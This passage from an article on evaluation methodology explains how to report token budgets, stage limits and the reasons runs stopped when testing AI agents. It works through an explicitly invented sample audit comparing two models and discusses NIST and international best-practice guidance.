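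| Unfinished runs | Whether the grader scores saved work, and how crashed runs count | An agent with a working exploit and no report seems to have found nothing |
| Outcomes | Successes and failures by reason for stopping, and the resources used | Readers can't separate capped failures from the rest |

The word "enforced" in the first row matters because evaluators sometimes list limits that their software doesn't enforce, such as Avanesyan and colleagues' limit on tool calls.

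Most of these fields need only a sentence, but the last one needs data, preferably a public file with one line per run and stage. Each line would give the task, outcome, reason for stopping, time, and uncached, cached and output tokens. Readers could then redo the cost and token comparisons themselves.

### A sample report

The following report is invented. It compares two models, X and Y, on an audit with three stages.

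| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 repositories, each with one known memory flaw; the agent receives no description of it |
| Success | A file that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
| Models | X and Y, both at high reasoning effort, each from its developer's own service; exact versions in the run file |
| Scaffold | Version 2.3; replaces old history with a summary at 130,000 tokens |
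| Token limits | 2, 8 or 32 million per run, including cached input, reasoning and summaries; checked before each model call |
| Stage limits | 10% for mapping, 45% for search, 45% for verification; unused tokens are lost |
| Other limits | 8 hours of wall time per run and 20 minutes per command; none on turns, tool calls, response length or money |
| Budget signal | The agent sees the tokens left in the current stage after every turn, counted in the same way as the limit |
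| Hardware | 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory per run; 20 runs at a time |
| Attempts | One run per repository at each limit; no feedback from the grader |
| Unfinished runs | A stage that reaches its limit passes on what it has; the grader tests every file saved by the end |
| Crashes | The evaluator repeats runs that fail because of the infrastructure: 9 of 1,200 |

No run reached the eight-hour limit. The results were as follows.

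| Model | Token limit | Flaws proved | Score | 95% interval | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 million | 24 | 12% | 8–17% | 1.5 million |
| X | 8 million | 70 | 35% | 29–42% | 3.4 million |
| X | 32 million | 116 | 58% | 51–65% | 6.5 million |
| Y | 2 million | 50 | 25% | 20–31% | 1.2 million |
| Y | 8 million | 84 | 42% | 35–49% | 2.1 million |
| Y | 32 million | 90 | 45% | 38–52% | 2.6 million |

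The next table gives the share of failed runs in which each stage reached its limit. One run can count under several stages.

| Model | Token limit | Failed runs | Mapping | Search | Verification | No stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 million | 176 | 10% | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| X | 8 million | 130 | 2% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| X | 32 million | 84 | 0% | 5% | 35% | 63% |
| Y | 2 million | 150 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
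| Y | 8 million | 116 | 0% | 20% | 5% | 78% |
| Y | 32 million | 110 | 0% | 3% | 1% | 96% |

An evaluator who tested only the 8-million limit and published only the scores would report 42% for Y and 35% for X. Readers would probably conclude that Y is slightly better at finding flaws.

The stopping reasons at that limit already suggest otherwise. Three quarters of X's failures had reached a stage limit, compared with 22% of Y's. If all those failures had become successes, X would have scored 84% and Y 55%. The actual scores at 32 million tokens were much lower than these upper bounds, but the bounds show that X had far more room to improve.

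The stage figures also show where X ran short of tokens. At 8 million tokens, verification reached its limit in 70% of X's failures and search in only 10%. X would probably have done better if it could have carried unused search tokens over to verification. Y had the opposite problem at 2 million tokens, where search reached its limit most often.

If we treat the two models' runs as independent, Y leads by 7 points at 8 million tokens, but the interval runs from about 2.5 points in X's favor to 16.5 in Y's, so the result doesn't settle which model is better at this limit. At 32 million tokens, X leads by 13 points, with an interval of 3 to 23.

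These intervals are simple to calculate because each repository has only one run per limit. Five runs on each of 40 repositories would also make 200 runs, but would give a less precise estimate of how the model does on new code. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never solves a given repository, the repeats would add no information, and the interval around a score of 45% would be about 15 points either way instead of 7.

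### What official guidance covers

Official guidance recommends reporting several of these fields, but the most recent international document mostly leaves agents to other documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* for automated evaluations in July 2026. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to report reasoning effort and uncertainty, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code.

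A report should also name the provider, because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or different numerical precision. A model with a shorter context length may need more frequent summaries, which affects how much work it can do within a token budget.

The document excludes agentic evaluations but says that many of its practices also apply to them. Its list of settings to record includes prompts and scoring but doesn't name limits on tokens, turns or time. It refers readers to AISI's work on cyber tasks for the effect of larger budgets.

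For agents, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to four other documents, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* and NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The network's document still linked to that draft in July.

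The draft is voluntary guidance that covers agent systems as well as language models. The NIST centre that wrote it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the NIST draft advises evaluators to document their protocol settings, consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft also treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice. These practices would give readers much of what they need to find failures in which the agent hit a budget limit, if the transcripts record why each run stopped.

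The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They argue that two agents can have the same average score even if one fails on the same 30% of tasks every time and the other fails on a different 30% each time. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to avoid.

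They also propose measuring whether an agent uses similar resources each time it attempts a task. For setting budgets, this is more informative than average use alone. If an agent needs 2 million tokens in one run and 6 million in the next, a limit set at the average of 4 million would stop the second run, even though the agent can do the task.

The sample report's single run per repository gives neither kind of information. For the same total number of runs, it estimates the average score more precisely than repeated runs on fewer repositories would, but an evaluator who wants to know how dependable a model is needs to repeat at least some tasks.

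NIST's separate guidance on uncertainty, NIST AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. With any method, the interval doesn't include the effect of the budget. For example, X's interval at 8 million tokens is 29% to 42%, but its score at 32 million is 58%. The interval describes how precisely the evaluator measured the score under the limit, so readers who take it as a range for the model's ability will be misled.

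That misunderstanding is more likely among readers who don't run evaluations. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and recommends that the guidance acknowledge non-technical readers. An insurer is unlikely to look through an appendix for stopping reasons. The share of capped failures should therefore appear next to the score, for example as "35% solved, 49% failed after reaching a limit, 17% failed without reaching one" for X at 8 million tokens (the figures total 101% because of rounding).

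### The cost of testing more than one budget

The main objection to these recommendations is that few evaluators can afford to test several budgets. The international network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

When all stages share one budget, reporting scores for smaller budgets takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator can calculate approximate scores from the logs of the long runs.

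The method doesn't work for separate stage limits like those in the sample report. With a smaller limit, the search stage would have ended earlier and passed different candidates to verification, and the logs don't record how verification would have handled them, so the evaluator has to run each budget separately. In the sample, the 32-million-token runs used about 1.8 billion tokens across both models, and adding the two smaller budgets raised the total to about 3.5 billion. If that is too many tokens, the evaluator could test the smaller budgets on a random quarter of the repositories and accept wider intervals.

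A high token limit also increases usage less than it might seem to, because many runs end long before they reach it. When the limit in the sample rose from 8 million to 32 million tokens, X's average use nearly doubled and Y's rose by about a quarter. The extra tokens went to runs whose results were still in doubt.

A pilot can show whether a higher limit is worth paying for. If a share *f* of all runs would reach the limit, the chance that a pilot of *m* runs contains none of them is

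(1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If none of 30 pilot runs reaches the limit, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all runs would. With only 10 pilot runs, the figure is about 26%, which is too high to rule out a serious effect. If 12 of the 30 runs reach the limit, it is clearly constraining the agent, and the evaluator can raise it before running the full test.

The pilot has to include every model and stage, since a limit that never stops one model may stop another most of the time. It should also use tasks that don't count towards the final score. The international network gives the same advice for adjusting prompts and other settings, and it applies to budgets because an evaluator could tune them, even unintentionally, to favor one model.

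If an evaluator raises the limit and repeats only the failed runs that reached the old one, the larger budget can look useful when it isn't. Suppose a model solves each task 30% of the time whatever the limit, and all its failures reach the limit. Of 100 runs, 70 fail. If the evaluator repeats those 70, about 21 succeed by chance, and the score rises from 30% to 51% even though the extra tokens made no difference. The evaluator can avoid this by continuing the stopped runs from where they ended, or by repeating the same tasks under the old limit for comparison.

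An evaluator who can afford to test only one budget can still report how many runs succeeded, how many failed after reaching a limit, and how many failed without reaching one. These counts require no extra runs. If money is short, they should probably take priority over most of the other fields, because they show whether a larger budget could have changed the result.
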